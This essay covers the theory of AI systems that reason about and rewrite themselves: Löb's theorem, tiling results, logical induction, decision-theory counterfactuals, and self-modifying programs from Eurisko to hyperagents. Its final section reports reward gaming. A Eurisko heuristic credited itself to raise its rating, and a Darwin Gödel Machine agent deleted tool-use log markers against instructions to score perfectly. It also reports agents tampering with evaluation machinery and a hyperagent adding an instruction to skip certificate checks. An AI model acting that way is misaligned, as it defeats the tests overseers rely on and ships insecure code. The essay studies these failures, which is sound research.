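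Fallenstein proposed model polymorphism, which replaces the number κ with a mathematical model in which the system's statements are true. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the basic idea in 2015 in HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic. They assumed that an extremely large set exists, built a model of higher-order logic inside it, and showed that a statement means the same inside the model as outside. Whatever higher-order logic proves is true in the model, so they could infer a statement from the fact that it is provable. Higher-order logic can't prove that the large set exists, and the full method needs an infinite series of such assumptions.

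An outside reviewer for the foundation pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a self-updating program, and that the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict. The two researchers also seemed to have no working checker inside HOL4 for the proofs a successor would produce. Soares agreed. The follow-up project had been slow because HOL4 needed work first.

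### Proving that a proof will exist

*AI reflection problem* takes up a less demanding method, based on an old suggestion by Wei Dai, a contributor to the same discussions. The program shows only that its successor's system proves the same things as its own, without trying to show that the successor's theorems are true. This is trivial if the two systems are identical.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a similar change to let a program accept itself. In the cooling example, the program would approve any successor that runs a schedule only when T proves the schedule safe. It can check this by reading the successor's code. It never has to infer Safe(s) from □Safe(s), so Löb's theorem doesn't block the approval.

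The designers have to make that inference instead. If they are right to trust T, every schedule the successors run will be safe, but any false axiom in T will pass to every successor. The series could also never move to a stronger system, because a successor that used one might run schedules that T can't prove safe, and so would fail the test.

A commenter on *AI reflection problem* also objected that an agent that chooses by consequences would have to judge its actions on the assumption that its own system is consistent. It could copy its theorem prover into a successor, but it couldn't justify copying its way of making decisions, because it couldn't prove that an action that is good under that assumption is also good without it. The method therefore suits a checker with a fixed standard better than an agent that weighs outcomes.

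### Provers verified down to the machine code

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa starts with a small proof checker that accepts only very simple steps. A user can replace it with a more powerful checker once the current one has accepted a proof that the new checker accepts only statements provable by the original rules. Milawa goes through a series of these replacements. This is a working form of self-modification, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle by proving that proofs exist in the original rules.

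Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa is sound, down to the machine code that runs it. In 2022, Myreen, Kumar and two colleagues presented Candle, a prover for higher-order logic verified in HOL4 in a similar way. HOL4 uses essentially the same logic as Candle, so it can't prove outright that Candle's theorems are true, just as the laboratory program couldn't for the machine in the storeroom. The proof instead assumes that a sufficiently rich universe of sets exists.

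The proofs also assume that the processor carries out its instructions as its formal model describes. If the chip overheats and flips a bit, the proofs guarantee nothing. Engineers can estimate how likely this is by testing chips, without any special logic. But they couldn't determine whether the assumption about sets is true by experimenting on the machine.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory program assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that its axioms are false, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that heat makes its checker accept any particular bad proof. Checking the same proof again on a cool machine greatly reduces the second risk but doesn't change the first. Over many rewrites, the risk from the axioms doesn't grow, because the same axioms underlie every rewrite, but the risk from the chip recurs with each check. If the program checked a million bad proofs once each, it would accept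 one on average. Yudkowsky's argument that proof adds no new risk at each step therefore depends on nearly deterministic hardware, which he took the inside of a computer chip to be. On a hot afternoon, the program would have to repeat its checks to be that reliable.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The obstacle from Löb's theorem may not arise if an agent needs only a high probability that its successor's conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

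Probabilistic agents can still run into paradoxes. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below 0.5", and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G a probability below 0.5, it knows that G is true and should give it 1 instead. If it gives G a probability of 0.5 or more, it knows that G is false and should give it 0.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz avoided this in 2013 by making the agent's knowledge of itself slightly imprecise. For any statement φ and any numbers a and b, their reflection principle is

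if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The agent is certain that its probability for φ lies within any open range that contains it, however narrow, but it is never certain of the exact value unless something else settles it. It can then give G a probability of 0.5 without contradiction, because it can't tell whether the value is exactly 0.5 or slightly less. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" proves that some consistent assignment of probabilities to all statements satisfies the principle, but no practical computer could work it out.

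In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction, a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each statement as a share that pays 1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on day n is the agent's probability for the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. As Levine explains, the prices must be good enough that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

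Prices that meet this standard have a property called self-trust. Roughly, if m is a day later than n,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

The symbol ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exact theorem blurs the threshold p slightly to avoid paradoxes like G. Suppose the laboratory program gives a 50% chance that a long job will finish before the room overheats. Under self-trust, if the program supposes that another night of calculation will lead it to put the chance above 90%, it should assign about 90% or more on that supposition. It uses its later estimate as an instrument reading, without having to prove that the instrument is sound.

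This is the best formal support so far for treating one's own reasoning as an ordinary object of study, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that its guarantee concerns the long run, and the probabilities it assigns early on can be almost anything. One of the foundation's advisers complained that a forerunner of the theory allowed a system to be certain of something it hadn't proved, provided it would change its mind with more computing time. Being well calibrated by day 3,000,000 does little to help a program that deletes its error-detection code on day 3. The second is that this self-trust concerns beliefs, while an agent approving a successor also has to know that the successor's later decisions will be good.

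### Tiling with expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch a proof that certain agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent gives the response it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because self-modification only changes its later responses, and it could have chosen those responses anyway. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chooses all its responses at once never has to trust a later decision.

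In the paper's strongest theorem, the agent makes each choice separately. It doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will choose by its present rule. The theorem assumes that every self-modification works and changes just one later response, that the agent's separate choices don't interfere with each other, and that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew which option was best.

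The last assumption is very strong. Suppose tomorrow the program will choose from 1,000 cooling schedules, and the best one will save 50 kilowatt-hours. It doesn't have to know today which schedule it will pick, but it must already expect to save at least 50. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that the assumption nearly breaks the requirement that successors be unpredictable.

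*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, it will prefer a self-modification by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow in the proof. Under further conditions, the average error of an agent that learns from experience falls to zero.

An average can approach zero while serious errors continue. Suppose the agent makes a bad decision in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By round 1,024 it has made 11 bad decisions, about 1% of the total, and by round 1,048,576 it has made 21, or 0.002%. It never stops making them, and a single bad rewrite may be irreversible. Demski and colleagues expect any realistic theorem of this kind to keep limits on self-modification, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

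These theorems also leave out the hardware. Demski and colleagues treat hardware details as unimportant if the machine runs the software faithfully, and they assume that the world rewards agents for what they do, regardless of how they decide. Soares's Heating Up game breaks this assumption because the box destroys the prizes if the agent calculates too much. The hot chip also breaks it. If long calculations corrupt the program's memory, the program may have good reason to switch to a simpler way of deciding, even if both ways would lead to the same choices on a cool machine.

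### Evidence instead of proof

Critics have doubted from the beginning that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. One commenter on the 2013 post thought there were so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them was very unlikely to be relevant. They saw no more reason to model a self-improving AI as a theorem prover than as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring. Yudkowsky answered that with a precise model, people can at least see exactly where it fails. He drew an analogy to chess, arguing that someone who can't describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a limited one.

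In the foundation's more formal review in 2016, four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts anonymously assessed three of the institute's papers. One adviser, commenting on Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, thought the obstacle was probably no problem for agents that reason with probabilities and use the kinds of evidence people have about their own reliability. Another expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped.

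Soares agreed with much of this, including that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He pointed out that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and that self-referential paradoxes aren't confined to logic. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether such research could change what sort of AI was built first.

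The critics seem right about Löb's theorem. The laboratory program can test its prover as it would test a thermometer. Suppose independent methods check 100,000 of the prover's results and find no errors. If future problems are like past ones, the program can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 in 100,000. The theorem doesn't prevent the program from learning this, because it is drawing a conclusion from the prover's record rather than trying to derive the prover's soundness from the prover's own axioms.

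Yudkowsky's point about repeated rewrites still holds, though. At an error rate of 3 in 100,000, a program that made 100,000 rewrites would have only about a 5% chance of completing them all without an error. It would need roughly 30 million error-free tests to be 95% confident that its error rate was low enough to raise that chance to 99%. It would also need some assurance that later rewrites would resemble the ones it had tested, which is doubtful if its successors are much more capable. Evidence is enough for an agent that changes itself rarely and can undo its mistakes, but an agent that makes many irreversible changes needs something stronger, whether proof or a better theory of evidence.

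A theorem about an agent with limited computing power and a chip with a known error rate could settle the question. It would have to limit the chance that the agent ever approves a harmful successor, while still letting the agent approve useful successors that reason as well as it does. It couldn't assume that the agent already knows how good its later choices will be. Computability theory may restrict what any such theorem can guarantee, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues for systems that verify their own modifications.

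Researchers could also study this by running a prover like Milawa on hardware with deliberate faults and letting it search for its own replacements. They could compare approving replacements by proof, by statistical test, or by both. If the statistical test let through no more harmful replacements than proof did over a very long run, the advisers' view would look much stronger. If harmful replacements built up under the test but not under proof, proof would be worth the extra effort, at least for the small part of a system that controls how the rest can change.

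## Can an agent treat its own decision as an event in the world?

The laboratory program's decisions affect how hot its chip will get. If those decisions are ordinary events, the program should be able to forecast them as it forecasts the weather. It often can, but problems arise when it uses such a forecast to make the decision.

### Deducing one's own action

Under the earlier rule, the program starts a heavy calculation whenever more than 50 jobs are waiting. With 60 in the queue, it can deduce from its code that it will start now. Suppose it then tries to compare starting now with waiting until evening. It starts now in every world consistent with its information, so its model contains nothing about what would happen if it waited.

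If the program reasons with probabilities and is certain it won't wait, it can't calculate how likely a rack is to overheat if it waits. It would have to divide the probability that it waits and a rack overheats by the probability that it waits, but both are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. If it reasons with logic and has proved that it won't wait, it can prove both that the racks will be safe if it waits and that they will melt if it waits, because a false statement implies anything.

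Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action. To evaluate any other action, it needs a counterfactual, an account of what would happen if it did something that it won't do. They wrote that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs that have access to each other's code:

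- The agent, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.
- The world, U, pays 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5.

The $10 bill is worth more, so we would expect the agent to find no proof with x greater than y and therefore take the 10. But let Q be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

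1. Suppose there is a proof of Q, and the agent searches long enough to find it.
2. In Q, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of Q is true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10, so "A = 10" is false. In logic, an if-then statement with a false first part is true, so the second half of Q is true as well.
5. Therefore, if Q has a proof, Q is true. The agent's proof system can work this out from the two programs.
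6. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves Q itself. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The proof is valid and Q is true, but the agent misuses Q. "If A = 10 then U = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take 10, yet the agent treats it as a forecast of what would happen if it did. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

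The example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent could instead use the first proof it finds about both actions and take whichever looks better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the world's program is so simple that the genuine proof is short. But if the world runs an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

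Learning from experience doesn't necessarily fix this either. In logical induction, where traders' bets set the probabilities, a trader can bet everything that taking 10 would turn out badly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that such bets don't count when the agent takes 5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

One reader of a LessWrong discussion thought that an agent like this had a mental quirk and showed nothing fundamental. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future machines to lose money this way. They study the problem because a standard way of formalizing decisions fails on it, even though it is about the easiest decision there is.

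### An action that only a cosmic ray could cause

A real agent can know its code perfectly and still be unsure of its hardware. Soares and Fallenstein show that this uncertainty can produce a different mistake, even if it solves the original problem by giving every action some chance of happening.

Suppose the laboratory program can run cooling schedule A, which saves 6 kilowatt-hours, or schedule B, which saves 10. When its hardware is sound it always runs A. There is a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray has corrupted its memory, in which case it runs B and also makes other errors that cost the equivalent of 50 kilowatt-hours. (The figures are invented.)

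The program now scores each schedule by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had run that schedule. If it has run B, it must be corrupt, so B is worth 10 − 50, or −40. A is worth 6, so it runs A. If it learned that it had run B, it would give up as much as 50 kilowatt-hours to have a technician reset it. This is evidential decision theory, and joint AIXI also uses its actions as evidence.

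The program is right that running B would be a sign of damage, but running B wouldn't cause the damage, and the chance of a cosmic ray is the same whichever schedule the program prefers. Running B is a sign of damage only because the undamaged program always rejects B, and it rejects B because running it is a sign of damage. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects to this kind of inference, in which an agent judges a choice by the circumstances in which it can imagine making it.

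This kind of evidence is still useful for inferring what has already happened, though it is a poor guide to which schedule to run. If the program finds on a hot afternoon that it has just run B, and its log records no reason, it should infer that its memory may be faulty and run a test.

An agent with sound hardware can lose money in the same way. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an investing agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly may send it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. Including losses from the scandal, such an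 agent loses about $100.2 million on average, while an agent that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

### Levi and Spohn's exception for present choices

Some philosophers would prevent these errors by denying that an agent should have probabilities for the options it is choosing between. Isaac Levi summarized this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction." He and Wolfgang Spohn defended it with arguments about bets, because philosophers often measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which they would bet on it.

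Suppose schedule A is worth 4 units less to the program than B, and someone offers a bet that pays out if the program runs A. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, the program should take it and run A, because the gain of 5 exceeds the 4 units lost by not running B. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the odds are the same but the gain is only 2, so the program should refuse. Spohn concluded that the odds have nothing to do with whether an agent accepts a bet on its own action. He also argued that probabilities for actions have no role in choosing, because an agent picks the option it likes best, however probable it was.

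In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers an agent that already prefers A to B. It would pay anything up to the full prize for a bet that it will run A, because it can then run A and collect. If its betting odds are its probabilities, it must be certain that it will run A. Then B is no longer a serious possibility, and the agent has nothing left to choose. Levi thinks probabilities for its own options are useless to an agent while it deliberates, though he doesn't say that having them is contradictory, and he allows the agent to predict its actions at other times.

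Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that an agent willing to run A and bet on A together may not be willing to take the bet alone. Similarly, a driver behind a slow car may be ready to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if unsure of changing lanes. Levi answers that an option is by definition something the agent can carry out if it chooses to. That is a reasonable assumption for an idealized agent, but a program on a hot chip may choose A and then run B because a bit has flipped.

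In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and betting odds. He is nearly certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less certain if a million dollars depended on it. So offering a bet can change the probability it was meant to measure. He also denies that an agent must be sure it will choose the best option, since it may be deliberating because it hasn't yet worked out which option is best.

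The exception also spreads to other events. Suppose the chance of a memory error today is 30% if the program starts its calculation and 10% if it doesn't. If the program puts the overall chance of an error at 20%, its probability of starting must be

(0.2 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5

If a program is not allowed to assign a probability to its own decision, it is not allowed to assign an overall probability to the memory error either. Levi and Spohn accept this consequence. It would be a loss for a program that looks after hardware, because a technician may need the overall probability to decide whether to keep a spare chip ready. The program itself needs only the 30% and the 10% to choose.

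One part of the program could make the overall forecast while another part compares options without using it. Rabinowicz describes people's minds in a similar way, though he doubts the separation is necessary. He thinks assigning probabilities to one's options can even help, for example by showing which options aren't worth much thought. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, imagine a person whose digital assistant assigns probabilities to the person's next actions. Whether the person then "has" those probabilities depends on what one counts as the agent. For a program with a forecasting module, the answer depends on how its designers divided up the code.

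Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words, and their main example is James Joyce. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce holds that agents can have beliefs about the actions they are considering. Those beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the actions that an agent can create new evidence by making up its mind, and the new evidence can outweigh earlier correlations. Joyce therefore lets a deliberating agent ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that this is close to what Levi's side wanted. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) similarly objects that Hájek's attack misses the most plausible version of the view.

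The critics seem right that an agent can have probabilities for its own options. But in both worked cases, the agent went wrong by breaking Joyce's rule. The agent in the five-and-ten problem judged the $10 bill using the fact that it wouldn't take that bill, and the laboratory program judged schedule B using the fact that it never ran that schedule. The rule is easier for a person to follow than for a program that reasons from its own source code, because the program has to determine which of its theorems to ignore, and almost any fact about the code could be a step in deducing its action.

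### Four repairs

Each of the repairs below gives an agent a way to evaluate actions it would not otherwise take.

| Repair | Five-and-ten problem | Cosmic-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Forced exploration | Learns to take $10 over many rounds | Runs B, if exploration is much commoner than corruption |
| Acting against proofs of one's own action | Takes $10 | No effect |
| Updateless decision theory, using proofs | Takes $10 | Finds no proof, so falls back on a default |
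| Functional decision theory | Takes $10, given the right model | Runs B, given the right model |

Forced exploration makes the agent sometimes take an action at random. If the laboratory program explores by running B once in every 1,000 decisions, only about 0.1% of its B runs come from corruption. B is then worth about 9.95, and the program starts to prefer it. With these figures, exploration has to be about 12 times as common as corruption for the program to prefer B, so a program on a chip that fails more often needs to explore more.

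Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing general from them. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Someone applying to be a security guard might get away with a single random theft that no interviewer could foresee, but an interviewer who can read the applicant's character would never hire a habitual thief. Exploration is dangerous, too, where mistakes are permanent. A program that makes 1,000 decisions a day would act at random about once a day, and the random action might be to turn off the fans.

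An agent can instead keep proofs from settling what it will do by taking any action it proves it won't take. LessWrong writers call this "playing chicken with the universe", a phrase used in the title *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would first look for a proof that it won't take 10. Taking 10 pays 10 according to the world's code, but Q implies that it pays 0, so a proof of Q would quickly lead to a proof that the agent doesn't take 10. If the first search is long enough to find that proof, the agent takes 10 and Q is false. Step 2 of the argument then fails, so Löb's theorem no longer gives a proof of Q. If the agent's axioms are true, it never finds a proof about its own action, and it takes the $10.

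The rule makes the agent resemble the contrary program that defeats every predictor. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) asks whether agents of this kind limit what anyone can predict, even with full information about them. The rule doesn't help in the cosmic-ray case, because the program is nearly certain that it will run A but has no proof. The rule could also be dangerous on faulty hardware. If a flipped bit contradicts one of the program's axioms, the program can prove anything. If it proves that it won't turn off the fans, the rule makes it turn them off.

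Updateless decision theory, which the tiling theorems used, has a proof-based version. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for an action that provably leads to each, and takes the first one it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the $10 outcome. Its proof system could prove that taking the $5 leads to $10 only if it proved that the agent won't take the $5. But an agent that found a proof that taking the $5 leads to $10 would take the $5, so a sound system can't contain that proof. The agent then finds the proof that taking the $10 leads to $10.

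False statements are harmless here because they make an untaken action look as good as possible, which leads the agent to take it. In the original problem, they made the untaken action look bad, so the agent avoided it. But this protection covers only the agent's own choices. Suppose the agent evaluates another program that can output High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and that always outputs Low. The system proves that the output isn't Medium, so it also proves that Medium would lead to 3. If the agent considers Medium before High, it concludes that Medium is best. The agent can therefore evaluate alternatives to its own choice but can't reliably evaluate alternatives to another program's output, which is the reverse of what naturalistic reflection requires.

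The proof-based agent also needs to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can always determine. It needs certainty about outcomes too, but in the cosmic-ray case it can't prove that schedule B will save 10 kilowatt-hours, because its hardware might fail.

Functional decision theory uses a model of causes and effects, and grew out of causal decision theory, the standard academic view. In causal decision theory, an agent finds its action in the model, cuts the links from the action's causes, and sets the action to each option in turn. Cutting the link from the cosmic ray to the schedule is enough to make the laboratory program run B. But causal decision theory treats the actions of two identical programs as separate. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma that gives each 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a copy thinks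 the other will cooperate with probability p, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

A functional agent changes the output of its decision algorithm instead of the output of one machine. Every copy then changes with it, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The cosmic ray doesn't change, because the algorithm's output doesn't affect it. The agent gets both cases right if someone gives it a model of where the algorithm is running and what depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in another programming language, or model an opponent that copies it only 80% of the time. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed a paper on the theory for a journal explains why he thinks it is wrong.

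### What the exception covers

None of this requires a special theory of the agent's hardware. In the cosmic-ray case, the program errs by letting its choice alter its estimate of the damage. It should instead give the memory fault the probability it would have in any other machine, and hold that probability fixed while comparing schedules. The program can also forecast its own decisions at other times, or pass the forecast to a technician. The only exception is that, while comparing its options, it shouldn't count the fact that it will reject one of them as a reason to reject it.

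It is harder to say where a decision begins in a machine. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal model represents the agent's action as a single node, while the real action comes from a collection of transistors. A model that changes only the final output would leave out the heat produced by computing it, which matters in cases like the Heating Up game. The agent therefore has to model its deliberation as an ordinary physical process, even while it treats the result as still open.

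A theory of counterfactuals that answered this question would start from a physical description of the world and determine what else changes when a decision changes. Copies of the agent should change, as should the heat of a calculation if the new decision requires a different calculation, but cosmic rays should not. Scott Garrabrant suggested that the lengths of proofs might show which consequences of an action are genuine. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where one action pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action pays 5. In that world, the proposal would count a consequence as genuine when intuitively it isn't.

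There may be no uniquely correct counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares them with probabilities, whose basic rules mathematicians could work out without first agreeing on what everyone ought to believe. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* forms alternatives by changing parts of a model of the world. The laboratory program could do this with a model too coarse to determine its own decision, so that both schedules remained possible. The model would still have to include the heat and the memory faults, and someone would have to decide what to leave out.

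Demski and Garrabrant point out that people manage without a theory. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think they would have to be blind to take the $5. This thought is absurd but harmless because the $10 is the better choice anyway. A program is in danger when it has an equally absurd belief about the better option. To test a proposed theory, researchers could give a program its full source code and a chip that sometimes fails. The program should take the $10 and run schedule B, but call a technician if it finds itself running a schedule that its calculations rejected.

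## What self-modifying AI programs show

Programs have been rewriting parts of themselves for more than forty years, so naturalistic reflection has some practical evidence as well as theory. These programs can examine and replace some of their own parts like any other object, but other parts stay fixed, usually including the tests that determine which changes are kept.

### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

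Eurisko, Yudkowsky's example of a haphazard self-modifier, searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, with labelled slots for when each one applied, what had created it and its worth. One heuristic proposed narrower versions of any operation that usually gave poor results but occasionally a very good one. Heuristics were operations too, so this heuristic could apply to others or to itself.

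The method could work under supervision. In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament with a fleet of imaginary warships he and Eurisko had designed, and he gave the program about 40% of the credit.

One of the heuristics that Eurisko created soon had almost the highest possible rating, and at first Lenat could not see why. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could also have changed any ordinary safeguard against this. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where they could not modify it. Another heuristic stated that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted, but Eurisko happened to delete that one early on.

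Eurisko had full access to its own code but didn't reason about where its ratings came from. It treated a high rating as a sign of a good heuristic, even when the heuristic had directly caused that rating. The episode is better evidence against letting a method set its own rating than against treating one's own code as an ordinary object. Lenat still responded by making an exception for some of the code, and later designers have done the same.

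### Coding agents that edit their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model connected to a Python program with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A model reads the log of a task that the agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

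The agents gave themselves an editing tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The scores below are the percentages of tasks solved on parts of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They reflect the language models of 2024 and early 2025, so the comparisons between versions now matter more than the scores.

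| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always picks the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| System keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The improvements also helped a newer model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

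These agents edit their own Python code with the same editor they use on other code, and the system tests the result on ordinary coding tasks. This is some evidence that a program needs no special method to study and repair its own code. But most of an agent's reasoning happens in the language model, and the agents cannot change its weights (the numbers that training sets). The tests and the rules for running the archive also stay fixed.

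A fixed test did not prevent a trick like Eurisko's. A separate experiment in the same paper used the system to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The test relied on markers that an agent's code wrote to the log when it used a tool. One agent, which could not edit the test but could edit the code that wrote the markers, got a perfect score by removing them, despite an instruction to leave them alone. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an investigation that found AI agents had also acted on the machinery that evaluated them earlier that year.

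An agent with a high score may still have poor descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) therefore designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine to judge an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 20 of 50 tasks and each of its three descendants solves 15, while agent B solves 15 and each of its three descendants solves 25. A has the better score, but A's clade has solved 32.5% of its tasks and B's has solved 45%, so the Huxley machine favours B. (The figures are invented.)

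In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley machine draws a success rate for each clade at random from the range that the clade's record makes plausible, then expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being chosen. Wang, Piękos and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine given the true value of every clade could imitate a Gödel machine, but the real system only has estimates. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine's score rose from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the Darwin machine reached 53.3% from the same start. The Huxley machine led by only two tasks, but it used less than half the computing time.

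### Editing the editor

The Darwin machine uses a fixed procedure to turn a failure into an instruction for an edit. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this procedure part of the program the system can edit. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's entire instruction was to modify any part of the code.

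After 100 rounds, the best hyperagents' accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper had risen from 0 to 0.71. The starting score was 0 because the answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. On a task of designing rewards for a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the researchers stopped the meta agent from changing, the final scores on the two tasks were 0 and 0.21.

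The researchers then tested whether the evolved meta agents were better at improving programs in general, by having them build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. In 50 rounds, the evolved meta agents raised the grader's accuracy from 0 to 0.62, even when they began with the original task agent. The original meta agent, working on the evolved task agents, reached only 0.10. But when both systems could keep editing everything for 200 rounds, the one with the evolved start reached 0.64 and the one with the original start reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance.

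The evolved meta agents had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had backfired. In one entry, the program recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far and that it was now accepting 94% of papers. This self-monitoring resembles the way the laboratory program compared its forecasting modules, and it supports the claim that the reliability of one's own reasoning is an ordinary empirical question, at least when an outside source supplies the correct answers.

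| System | What it edits | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its heuristics and, at first, any other code | A small protected part, added later |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The Python code around a language model | The model, the tests, the archive's rules and the procedure for proposing edits |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same kind of code | The model, the tests and its own rule for choosing agents |
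| Hyperagents | The Python code, including the procedure for proposing edits | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the archive's rules |

In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that fixed, human-designed loops will limit such systems, because an agent can outgrow a method of checking that suited its earlier abilities. However, an agent that controls the method could make its checks easier to pass. Keeping the tests fixed avoids that danger, but as a result none of these systems has shown that it can safely revise the standard by which it judges itself.

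A system can still learn the wrong thing from a fixed test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave a hyperagent coding tasks involving self-signed security certificates. The meta agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

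### Whether a failure guides the edit

A system's score can rise because it diagnoses and repairs its failures, or because it makes varied changes and keeps the ones that happen to help. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) found a way to tell them apart using the Darwin machine's public logs. When the machine bases an edit on a failed task, it picks the task at random from the agent's failures. If the choice of failure makes no difference to the edit, the edit should repair that failure about as often as any of the others.

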